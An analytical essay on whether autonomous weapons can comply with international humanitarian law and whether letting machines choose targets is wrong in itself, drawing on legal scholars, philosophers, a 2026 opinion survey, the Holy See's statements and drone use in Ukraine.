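An enemy air-defence radar is about the easiest target to leave to a machine. It is military by nature, and the Harpy munition detects it by its signal. Sari points out that the hostile signal defines this category of target, so detecting it is enough to identify the object.

Many objects are military only some of the time. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets this definition, but a hotel meets it only while troops are staying there. The ICRC compares two weapons. One searches for a type of enemy submarine and is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. The other searches for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, and may well attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. A better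 camera would not solve this problem, because the trucks may differ only in who is using them and why.

People are even harder for a weapon to classify. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder a rifle and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy to get help. The law protects soldiers from the moment they surrender or can no longer defend themselves, which may be seconds after the weapon classified them.

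Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on their intentions. The ICRC's example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but not if it is to help the enemy. Soldiers find such cases difficult too, but they can sometimes question the person or wait. When in doubt, they must presume the person is a civilian. A machine could apply the same presumption by holding fire whenever there was doubt, but it could then attack very few people.

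The law requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, but not to be certain. Sari shows that armies differ on how sure they must be. Norway requires a target to be more likely lawful than not. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial".

When 2% of the objects in the earlier invented example were real targets, about 66% of those the classifier accepted were real, which would meet Norway's standard but probably not France's. When only one object in 500 was a target, the figure fell to 16%, which would meet neither. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on what the attack would gain and how much harm a mistake would do.

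### Proportionality

Software can estimate how many people an explosion would kill. The rule of proportionality also requires somebody to decide whether that number would be excessive compared with the military advantage, such as destroying a radar. The two have no common unit, and the treaty doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given advantage would justify.

One could train a program on commanders' past decisions. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that such a program needs examples with precise labels, but the rule may be vague by design, to leave room for context and expert judgement. The program would also learn from commanders who valued civilian lives too little.

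The military advantage of an attack and the expected harm to civilians both change during an operation. Destroying a bridge may be very useful an hour before an enemy column crosses it and nearly useless an hour afterwards. A market square may be empty at dawn and crowded by ten. The attacker also has to count foreseeable indirect harm, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity.

Governments disagree about how widely to measure the military advantage. Britain, Germany and several others consider the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for munitions that destroy separate radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, since each strike helps to open the same gap in the defences. But if the strikes have no such connection, each must be justified by its own advantage. Otherwise a commander could excuse the deaths around a trivial target by pointing to the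 value of the whole campaign.

An autonomous weapon adds the problem that its expected harm may seem acceptable even when one of its possible strikes would not be. Suppose a munition is equally likely to find a missile launcher in any of 20 places. Nobody is near 19 of them, but a strike at the other would kill 20 people queuing at a clinic. The expected number of civilian deaths is one, which a commander might accept to destroy a launcher, but the same commander would never accept 20. The ICRC holds that every possible strike must be lawful, so the commander must exclude the clinic or not launch. This seems right, since the commander knows about the queue and can easily exclude the clinic from the search area. Taken literally, though, this rule would forbid almost any launch, because a crowd could conceivably turn up anywhere. The ICRC avoids this by limiting the assessment to changes that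 are reasonably foreseeable.

### The duty to cancel

Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would violate distinction or proportionality. Sari cites the British military manual's example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the formation moves elsewhere. A pilot who learns of the move can turn back, but a munition that nobody can contact will continue the attack.

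If children run up to a vehicle and only the munition's camera records them, their presence has not become "apparent" to any person, but the attacker may still have broken the law. Attackers must also take precautions when choosing a weapon, and the ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have made possible. If the army could feasibly have used a remotely operated drone, whose pilot would have seen the children, the law may have required it to do so, but a tank crew with half a second to stop a rocket has no such alternative.

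The Harpy already cancels its attack if the radar it is targeting stops transmitting. Sari suggests programming weapons to disengage whenever they detect a risk to civilians or civilian property, so they would not need to compare civilian harm with military advantage. He admits that this would severely limit their usefulness. An enemy could protect a launcher by parking it beside a bus. The weapon would also still have to detect people inside buildings.

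### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype "ethical governor" that attempted to weigh military advantage against civilian harm. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sat between the software that proposed an attack and the weapons of a simulated drone.

The team gave the governor two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions came from the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are an army's own orders about when to use force. Obligations came from the rules of engagement for the mission, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The governor kept the law of war in a long-term memory that nobody could change without special two-key permission, and the orders for each mission in a short-term one. It checked each proposed attack as follows:

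1. It turned sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". The identification of the target had to reach a level of certainty set before the mission.
2. It compared these statements with the prohibitions. If any prohibition applied, it blocked the attack.
3. It looked for an obligation to attack. If there was none, it also blocked the attack, so the absence of a prohibition was not enough.
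4. It tried different weapons and release positions to find the one that would destroy the target with the least other damage.
5. It compared that damage with a table. A target of importance 1 justified no damage to civilians or their property, 2 justified low damage, 3 and 4 medium, and 5 high. If every option caused too much damage, it blocked the attack.

In one simulation the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as cultural landmarks. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings, and allowed the attack although it might kill the people in the taxi.

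The funeral shows how much the governor's decision depends on the facts it receives. The rule that stopped the attack concerned the place rather than the mourners. If the same people had met in a field, that rule would not have applied, and the software would have had to identify which of them were civilians. The program included an instruction to hold fire and call for friendly forces if a target had surrendered or was wounded, but something else had to recognise the surrender. The team acknowledged that it was a "major assumption" that machines could identify targets accurately despite the confusion of war.

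The table does not solve the problem of proportionality either, because somebody has to decide that a convoy has an importance of 2 and that harm to a family in a taxi counts as low damage. Arkin's values were hypothetical, and at importance 5 they permitted even high damage. The governor applied these value judgements consistently, but people had made them before the situation arose.

### Whether machines would break the law less often

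Arkin expected machines to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot feels neither fear nor anger, and it does not have to defend itself. Soldiers at a checkpoint may shoot at an approaching car because they are afraid it contains a bomb, but an army can let a robot wait, even if it might be blown up. Routledge, which published Arkin's book on the subject, says only that the first steps toward robots that "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity" are within reach in the future.

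Robots don't fear for their lives. This is a good argument for using them, but it supports remotely operated robots almost as well as autonomous ones, because a drone pilot on another continent is in no physical danger. Anger is a better reason to prefer autonomy, since a distant pilot may still want revenge for a friend, although the officer who sets how certain the weapon must be before it fires may want revenge too. An autonomous weapon also can't refuse an unlawful order, as a soldier can, unless somebody has built in the refusal and nobody has switched it off.

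Shany (2025) raises a different objection in *Programmed to Obey*, that weapons could comply strictly with IHL and still be incompatible with its humanitarian ethos. For example, the law generally allows a soldier to shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep, but some soldiers would not. An army could program a weapon with stricter rules than the law's, but only for situations somebody thought of in advance.

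Both sides have very little direct evidence. Arkin's simulations used invented weapon data and targets that the drone had already identified. They show only that rules can block an attack when the facts are available, not that a robot would commit fewer violations in a war. The *Vincennes* disaster shows that people under stress can make terrible mistakes with accurate data, but it doesn't establish that a machine would have avoided them. A fair test would give soldiers and machines the same targets and information, then count the unlawful attacks by each. Nobody seems to have published one. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use his design, and that researchers get little or no feedback after handing in such projects.

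### Whether a person must assess each strike

Even a machine with a better record than soldiers might be unlawful if the law requires a person to assess every strike. Lawyers disagree about what Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do, and when they must do it.

On one reading, a person must assess each strike in the circumstances at the time. Article 36's *Remarks to session on 'Possible challenges to IHL'* (2015) come close to this, stating that humans must apply the rules attack by attack and that a machine's calculations are not legal judgements. The drafting history gives this reading some support. According to the official commentary, which Jensen quotes, most delegations wanted the phrase to cover every situation, including not only decisions at headquarters but also close combat in which junior officers have to make serious decisions.

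On the other reading, a commander can make the assessment before launch, provided the weapon's effects can be foreseen and limited. SIPRI (2023) describes apparent agreement that users need at least some knowledge of how the weapon works and how it will interact with its surroundings. Miller adds that commanders do not directly control each engagement anyway, and that their responsibility rests on broader control of the operation. Arkin similarly considers a human to be in the loop "at the highest level" because somebody must give the robot its mission, which is a much looser use of the phrase than Human Rights Watch's.

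The ICRC wants strict new limits but accepts a demanding version of the second reading. It treats each strike on a particular person or object as a separate attack that begins when somebody activates the weapon, so the user must assess all the possible strikes at that moment. It cites the amended protocol on mines, which applies several similar rules from the time a soldier lays the mine.

Sari objects that nobody can finish verifying a target before it has been found. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object on the sensor is a launcher and not a lorry. The treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which he takes to mean the specific objects. He argues that proportionality has the same problem, since the harm and the advantage depend on which target the weapon selects. So some of the checking remains to be done after launch, whether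 by a person, by the machine or through a rule that makes the machine break off the attack.

His objection is convincing about verification, but it less clearly shows that a pre-launch assessment is always insufficient, because the duty is only to do what is feasible. If a commander has studied an area thoroughly and no available weapon would allow a later check, perhaps nothing more is feasible. The danger is that an army could make later checks impossible by buying only weapons without radio links.

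Jensen goes further than either reading, arguing that the treaty requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it. He says the standard should be the "best application possible", not the best "humanly possible". In 2019 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, similarly said that human control was a useful means of following the law but not an end in itself. The treaty doesn't specify that "those who" plan attacks must be people, but this is weak evidence for Jensen's view, since its drafters had little reason to do so in 1977. Jensen is also largely describing future machines, so his argument alone would not permit an army to leave judgments of proportionality to a current one.

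### A warship and a town

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to find one class of enemy warship within a small area of open sea, for an hour. Warships are military by nature, and the commander can find out which merchant ships are due to pass. Two things might still go wrong, since the weapon could mistake another ship for its target or the warship could surrender. If tests show that the weapon rarely confuses ships and there is no sign of a surrender, the second reading probably allows the launch. The first reading forbids it unless somebody can check what the weapon has detected before it strikes, even though that check might protect hardly anyone.

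If the commander sends a weapon into an inhabited town to destroy fighters' pick-up trucks, he or she can foresee that some civilian trucks will match the target profile, because civilians drive the same trucks. The ICRC would call this an indiscriminate attack. Searching for tanks instead would make distinction much easier, but proportionality would remain a problem because nobody can know at launch who will be standing beside a tank when the weapon finds it. Under both readings, the law forbids the truck mission and very probably the tank mission.

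The choice of reading matters most between these extremes, as when a weapon searches for tanks on a country road with a few farmhouses. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) would vary the requirement with the situation. They consider it deeply problematic to leave a weapon unrestrained after launch, especially among civilians, but think milder control may be enough for certain defensive systems and very limited environments. That would allow the ship's gun but not the truck hunter. A commander could still dispute how many farmhouses would rule out using the weapon on the country road.

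### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Commanders cannot test a classifier just before an attack, so they rely on an earlier review of the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct one when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, so a weapon approved for use at sea may still be unlawful in a town.

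A reviewer can measure how far an ordinary shell strays and assume that later shells will behave similarly, but a weapon's software can change after the review. A manufacturer may send an update, an army may add new target profiles, or the weapon may learn from what it encounters. The ICRC holds that a state must review the weapon again if the changes affect how it selects or engages targets. Such a review would be impossible for a weapon that keeps learning during an attack, and the ICRC thinks such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature. Sari notes that if a weapon adjusts its own target profiles, it becomes unclear whether the weapon is applying the operator's legal classification or making a new one.

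Freezing the software before each mission solves that problem, but each update still has to be tested. To be 95% confident that a classifier mistakes fewer than one in 1,000 non-targets for targets, a tester would need to show it about 3,000 representative non-targets and see no errors. An army that updates its software every week would have to repeat this test every week. It could reuse recorded images, but engineers might gradually tune the software to those images, and the software would then pass the test without being any safer in the field.

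Small updates can also go unreviewed if a state examines only significant ones. In the earlier example of five teams, a series of tolerable changes raised the error rate more than sevenfold. A reviewer would need to compare each new version with the last one that passed a full review, not just with the version before it.

The organisation Article 36 has proposed that reviewers also assess whether a weapon allows enough human control, alongside a separate legal duty to ensure that control. This would make reviewers examine how people will use the weapon. But states review their own weapons, and a government that adopts Jensen's reading of the treaty could pass a weapon that the ICRC would reject.

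## Whether it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill

A weapon that passed the strictest legal review might still be wrong to use. Many people feel that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however well it makes that decision. People can easily confuse this objection with worries that the machine will make mistakes or that no one will be responsible for what it does, so it helps to compare two cases without those problems.

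An enemy soldier is guarding a bridge alone. In the first case, an officer watches him on video for a minute, decides to kill him and fires a missile. In the second, the officer sends a munition to attack any armed soldier within 100 metres of the bridge, and it finds him and strikes. In both cases the soldier is a lawful target and dies at the same moment, and the strike harms nobody else. Suppose also that the munition makes no more mistakes than the officer would, and that the officer will answer for the launch.

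If the second strike is worse, the harm cannot explain why. An officer chose to use force in both cases, but someone considered whether to kill this particular man only in the first. Philosophers and lawyers have given several reasons why that might matter.

### Deliberation and dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argued that armies have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill. His argument runs roughly as follows:

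1. Nobody may take a life arbitrarily, even in war.
2. A killing is arbitrary unless someone has weighed the reasons for and against it.
3. Only a human can weigh them, because this takes judgement and not just the application of rules.
4. When a weapon selects its own target, no human has weighed the reasons for killing that person.
5. So the killing is arbitrary, even if the target was lawful.

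Asaro drew on due process in court. Suppose a judge convicts a defendant by tossing a coin, and the defendant happens to be guilty. He gets the sentence he deserved, but the judge has still wronged him by not considering his case. So a bad procedure can wrong someone without changing the result. This is harder to apply to war, because enemy soldiers don't get a hearing. The law lets an army attack them because they are combatants, regardless of what each of them has done.

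The fourth premise is also doubtful in the bridge case, because the officer did weigh the reasons for killing whoever was guarding the bridge. The premise is more plausible if the munition searches a whole province for a week, since the officer then knows almost nothing about the people it might kill.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, put more weight on the relation between killer and victim in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He argued that when someone takes a life, a human being has to bear the moral burden of that death, and that a machine cannot do this because it has no morality and cannot die. He concluded that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, and called for a moratorium on these weapons. In later work he described the wrong as a violation of dignity, because being killed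 by such a weapon reduces a person to a mere object.

A common reply is that the soldier at the bridge is no worse off in the second case. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons do not threaten their victims' dignity more than other weapons do. A person under bombardment suffers much the same fear and injuries whether a person or a machine picked the target.

Heyns's supporters can answer that we can wrong people without making them worse off. Most of us think it is wrong to mutilate a dead soldier's body, even though he cannot suffer from it. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only harm matters. But to show that an autonomous strike is a wrong of this kind, Heyns still needs an account of what dignity requires from an enemy who is allowed to kill you.

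### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, began with the killer's motives. They imagined a racist who joins an army that is fighting a just war, because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. Something still seems wrong with what he does, although a decent soldier might have killed the same people. From cases like this they argued, in outline:

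1. Anyone who decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons, such as stopping an unjust attack.
2. A machine cannot act for such reasons, because it does not act for reasons at all.
3. So a machine's decision to kill is morally deficient in at least one respect, even if a good soldier would have made the same decision.

They also argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so machines could never fully reproduce it. The bridge case sets that argument aside by assuming that the munition performs as well as the officer.

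The racist is a poor model for a machine because he has bad reasons and a munition has none. A falling rock has no reasons either, and we don't usually complain that it killed someone without the right motive. If the weapon is an instrument, the reasons that count are the officer's, and these may be excellent. Purves and his colleagues could reply that the officer's reasons explain why the weapon was launched but not why it chose this man. That is true, but it repeats Asaro's complaint that nobody considered the man. The argument from reasons therefore seems to add little to the argument from deliberation.

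### Respect for an enemy

Robert Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect* (2016), with an argument that does not depend on a responsibility gap. He built on a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, *War and Massacre*, which held that even in combat we must treat an enemy as a person. We do so by directing our hostility at something about him that justifies it, such as the rifle he is aiming at us. Sparrow's argument is roughly:

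1. It is permissible to kill an enemy only in a way that is compatible with respect for his humanity.
2. Such respect requires a relation between two people, in which the attacker recognises the target as a person.
3. A machine cannot recognise anyone as a person, and when it selects the target, no human stands in that relation to him either.
4. So it is wrong to let a machine select people to kill, even when they are lawful targets.

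The obvious objection is that older weapons seem to allow no more respect for their victims than autonomous ones do. An artillery crew may never see the people it shells, and a soldier who lays a mine has no idea who will step on it. If a relation of respect can hold between people 20 kilometres apart, it is hard to see why letting software choose the target would end it.

One answer is that an artillery officer decides to attack a particular place at a particular time, and could hold fire on learning that the men there were burying their dead. Nobody has that opportunity with a mine. Sparrow's supporters could accept that anti-personnel mines are disrespectful too. Most countries have banned them, although mainly because they maim civilians. The argument about the officer's decision is less convincing when artillery shells a map square at night in case somebody is there. Armies have often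 done that, so either it was wrong or respect for an enemy requires very little.

Sparrow also argued that what counts as respect depends partly on convention, as it does in the treatment of corpses. If people generally regard being hunted by a machine as being treated like vermin, then an army that uses machines to hunt people expresses contempt for them. This explains why letting software choose targets might be disrespectful even though killing from a distance is not. But it also makes the objection depend on public attitudes, which may change as people get used to these weapons.

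### If machines killed fewer civilians

All these arguments become harder to defend if machines turn out to break the law less often than soldiers. Suppose that 100 strikes kill ten civilians when people choose the targets and six when machines do. An army that insisted on human choice out of respect for enemy soldiers would kill four more civilians in every 100 strikes, and would find it very hard to justify those deaths to the civilians' families.

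Someone who thinks dignity is absolute can compare the case to torture, which many people would forbid even if it saved lives. The comparison is weak because a torture victim suffers something terrible that he would otherwise escape, while the soldier at the bridge dies either way. If dignity is one consideration among several, four lives seem to outweigh it.

A better reply is that the army may not have to choose. It could require a person to select each target and give the machine only the power to block the strike, for example when it detects a child. This would keep human deliberation and prevent some human errors. The conflict would remain where the radio link fails or a person has no time to decide. Nobody has shown that machines would kill fewer civilians, but an objection that holds only while machines are worse is not an objection to machine killing in itself.

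### The Martens Clause and public opinion

Since Sparrow's argument depends partly on what people think, public opinion matters to the moral case. Some campaigners believe it also matters to the legal case, because of the Martens Clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed the clause at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under its modern form, in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

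Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On the narrowest reading, it is a reminder that customary law still applies when treaties are silent. On a middle reading, it helps in interpreting unclear rules. On the broadest reading, a weapon can be unlawful just because it offends humanity or the public conscience. A ban based on public opinion alone would need the broadest reading, which has little support in practice. In 1996 the International Court of Justice cited the clause in its opinion on nuclear weapons, but it could not conclude that using them would be unlawful in every circumstance.

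There is also the question of what the public thinks. The January 2026 survey by Jungherr and colleagues, published that May, is among the more careful attempts to find out. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people online in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. They rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine:

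| | Decision support | Person in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, though the gap was smaller in China and Taiwan. Removing the person reduced support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones, which helps explain why the autonomous lethal system was rated lowest everywhere.

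Yet the average rating for the autonomous lethal system fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The scale runs from 1 to 7, so its middle is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place.) People liked this use least, but on average they did not reject it, which makes it harder to claim that the public conscience already forbids such weapons.

The question may have made the weapon seem more acceptable by describing a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units", which could mean vehicles rather than people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled opposition would matter more if the question described an attacking weapon. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and several other countries that fight with these technologies or develop them.

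The survey separately measured moral opposition, for example by asking whether people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Those who agreed with such statements were no less favourable to military AI in general, but they were less favourable to the autonomous lethal system. The standardised association was −0.17, much weaker than the 0.74 for believing that AI benefits society.

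Public opinion also changes with circumstances. In a 2016 survey experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more willing to use autonomous weapons when these would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when other countries were doing so. A moral objection to a weapon should probably not weaken because a rival is developing it too. This suggests that polls measure a mixture of moral conviction and fear, and cannot support a ban on their own, though they can show that a government that banned these weapons would have some public sympathy.

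### The Holy See's position

Religious leaders have also claimed to speak for the public conscience. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, told the expert group in August 2024 that growing concern about military AI was a "conscience publique" that states could not ignore. Pope Leo XIV wrote in his May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of teaching), *Magnifica humanitas*, that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026). On 30 October he asked the states due to meet in Geneva to take steps towards a ban, and said that "Machines are tools, not persons", according to UNN's *Machines are tools*.

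In a position paper to the November review conference, the Holy See argued that machines "can make only calculations", whereas moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and "recognizing others as people" (quoted in Angelus News' *Holy See to UN weapons conference*). According to RIIAL's summary of the paper, *Santa Sede*, the Holy See considers obedience to IHL necessary but not sufficient, because obedience alone leaves open whether armies may delegate lethal force at all. The paper cites the Martens Clause in support, since conduct that no rule expressly forbids may still offend the public conscience.

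This argument is close to Sparrow's and has the same gap. Even if a machine only calculates, the officer who launches it can exercise conscience. The Holy See has to show that conscience must also be exercised in choosing each target. It partly does this in its paper by insisting that people need a real opportunity to question a machine's recommendation and refuse to use force. It therefore rejects nominal supervision as well as full autonomy. An analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds has hardly recognised anyone as a person, so the checks that the Israeli officers described would be wrong under this part of the argument, even though a human made every decision.

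The Holy See's objections have not always been limited to autonomy. In 2014 it said that autonomous weapons, "like drones", had a serious deficit that respect for international humanitarian law could not cure, as Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014) records. Most drones had pilots who chose each target, so the objection must have been at least partly to killing from a distance.

In 2026 the Holy See called more specifically for a moratorium on developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, and for a ban on any that "target human beings" or are likely to kill or injure people by accident, according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

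### People and objects

A modest version of the moral objection best survives these replies. If a person could feasibly consider a strike on other people before it happens, an army needs a good reason to use a weapon that removes that opportunity. Someone who considers a strike can decide against it, as some soldiers would if the enemy were asleep. The soldier at the bridge dies in both cases, but the officer could have looked at him and spared him only in the first.

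Some people will think that a chance of mercy is worth nothing to someone who was killed anyway. Even those who value that chance should admit that other things can outweigh it, such as a large reduction in civilian deaths, so the objection does not by itself support an absolute ban. It applies more strongly to artillery and mines the less their users deliberate, and it hardly applies when there is no time to deliberate. Heyns himself was concerned about losing deliberation where it was feasible.

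A weapon that shoots down missiles or empty drones kills nobody if it works properly, so the objection does not apply to it. Cordula Droege of the ICRC does not want to ban every autonomous weapon but sees machines targeting people as a moral line, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told states that machines "cannot understand the value of human life", as Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reported. He also favours a ban on weapons that target people.

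Tanks and warships are harder to classify. A munition that finds tanks by their shape is aimed at an object, but its user knows that three or four people are probably inside. If it is wrong to kill a soldier whom nobody has considered, it is still wrong when he is in a tank. But a tank's crew can stop matching the target profile by climbing out, while a soldier on foot cannot stop looking like a person. This helps only if the crew know the munition is coming and can get far enough from the tank before it hits.

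The Holy See's wording may not cover the tank's crew. The second half of the prohibition does not clearly apply, because their deaths would not be accidental if the attacker expects and wants to disable the tank with them in it. The first half applies only if a weapon that targets a crewed vehicle also "targets human beings". That seems the better reading morally, but it would prohibit autonomous attacks on nearly every tank and warship.

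## The military case for autonomy and its risks

How much armies would lose by giving up such attacks depends on why they want machines that fire by themselves. Supporters usually give four reasons: jamming cuts the radio link to the operator, some incoming attacks are too fast for a person to respond to, armies have more machines than people to run them, and machines may hit targets more precisely and with less danger to an army's own soldiers. Most of the recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where both sides use huge numbers of drones and constantly jam each other's signals.

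### Jamming

The typical weapon in the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies into its target using video from its camera. An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link until it hits. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, while larger ones disrupt signals over a much wider area. Hills also block the signal, as do Ukraine's own jammers at times.

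For an ordinary drone:

chance of a hit = chance that the link survives × chance of a hit given a link

With target lock, software steers the drone to a target the pilot has marked, so the link only has to last until the pilot marks the target. In the following invented example, pilots and software each hit 60% of the time when nothing interrupts them.

| | Link survives until lock-on | Link survives until impact | Hits with a pilot steering | Hits with software steering after lock-on |
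|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light jamming | 95% | 90% | 54% | 57% |
| Strong jammer beside the target | 90% | 20% | 12% | 54% |
| Strong jamming everywhere | 10% | 5% | 3% | 6% |

Target lock helps most against a jammer beside the target, because the pilot can mark the target while the drone is 500 metres away and the software doesn't need the link after that. It makes hardly any difference under light jamming. It also doesn't help much when jamming is strong everywhere, because the drone rarely gets close enough for the pilot to mark anything. To do much better in those conditions, a drone would need another kind of link or the ability to find a target by itself.

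### Hit rates in Ukraine

CSIS reports that 10 to 20% of drone attacks succeed without automatic guidance and 70 to 80% succeed with it. Bondar got these figures from interviews with people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on them, but nobody seems to have measured the rates. Operators also told her that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time without guidance, so the software probably helps a poor pilot much more than a good one. Even the overall success rate without guidance is uncertain. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that manual hit rates had fallen to 30 to 50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

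Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module called the TFL-1, claimed a smaller improvement. He said the module made strikes two to four times as effective for 10% more money, according to *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025), which cited a company press release.

Two units that bought the module had very different results, according to a November 2025 Le Monde report summarised in UNIAN's *Україна різко поліпшила ефективність ударів своїх FPV-дронів*. An operator in military intelligence said that all ten of his launches hit vehicles sheltering where the terrain blocked the radio signal. The Nemesis brigade hit with ten out of 20, no better than its usual 50%, though other units averaged 30 to 35%. The brigade did not know whether poor cameras or Russian rifle fire had caused the failures.

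Both results fit the example above, since guidance should help most where a pilot would lose the link and least where a good unit already does well without guidance. But the samples are too small to prove much. Ten hits out of 20 is compatible with a true hit rate from about 27% to 73%.

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a more careful test that the government ran in 2026. Drones from seven manufacturers had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Drones from six manufacturers hit it in at least two of three attempts. A drone that hits only half the time would have a 50% chance of doing this, so the result is weak evidence about any one product. But six successes out of seven suggest that most of the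 products hit more often than they miss, at least on a test range. The ministry doesn't mention jamming, rifle fire or an enemy trying to hide.

A vehicle's crew can also reduce the damage a hit does. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* notes that Russian vehicles now carry nets and bar armour as well as jammers. Better steering overcomes the jammers, but the drone may still be caught in a net.

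The number of drones with automatic guidance is even harder to find out. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year, according to CSIS. For 2025, the largest order on record seems to be for 33,000 guidance kits from the company Auterion, reported in *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones* (Katsimon, 2025), which cites the Financial Times. That would be about 1% of the 3 million FPV drones reported in UNN's *3 million FPV drones delivered to the Defense Forces in 2025* (2025). In July 2026 Auterion announced another 50,000 guided drones with the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall, according to Breaking Defense (2026). This order would be under 1% of the 6 to 7 million small FPV drones that Ukraine will make in 2026, according to an estimate cited by the Ukrainian outlet NV.

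These percentages are minimums, because the last two each count only one supplier and many others sell similar products. In September 2025 Azhnyuk expected most front-line drones to have such guidance within six to nine months. Known orders fall far short of that, though there seems to be no public count covering every manufacturer. The defence ministry says the number of successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold in 2026, but doesn't give the starting number.

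A fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone is a cheaper answer to jamming. Nobody can jam it, and the pilot can watch and steer until impact. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who once chaired Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia's cables had proved far more effective than AI guidance. A soldier in the same article called the AI "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. Software has improved since then, but an army can still sometimes defeat jamming by using a cable to keep a person connected to the drone, though not if the drone has to fly 200 kilometres.

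### Speed

The time a person has to react is the distance to the threat divided by its speed. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second covers 2 kilometres in under seven seconds. Against such threats, a ship's gun or a tank's active protection system has to choose its own targets. Those targets are incoming objects, though, which the system can identify largely by their speed and direction.

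Many threats are slower. The Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, flies at roughly 50 metres per second and takes about 40 seconds to cover the same 2 kilometres. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system that automates up to 95% of intercepting one. An operator still picks the most important target and confirms the attack, according to LB.ua's *Федоров* (2026). *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes a similar process for an interceptor called the LITAVR, in which the operator checks the target by eye and presses a button, and the aircraft then flies to the target by itself.

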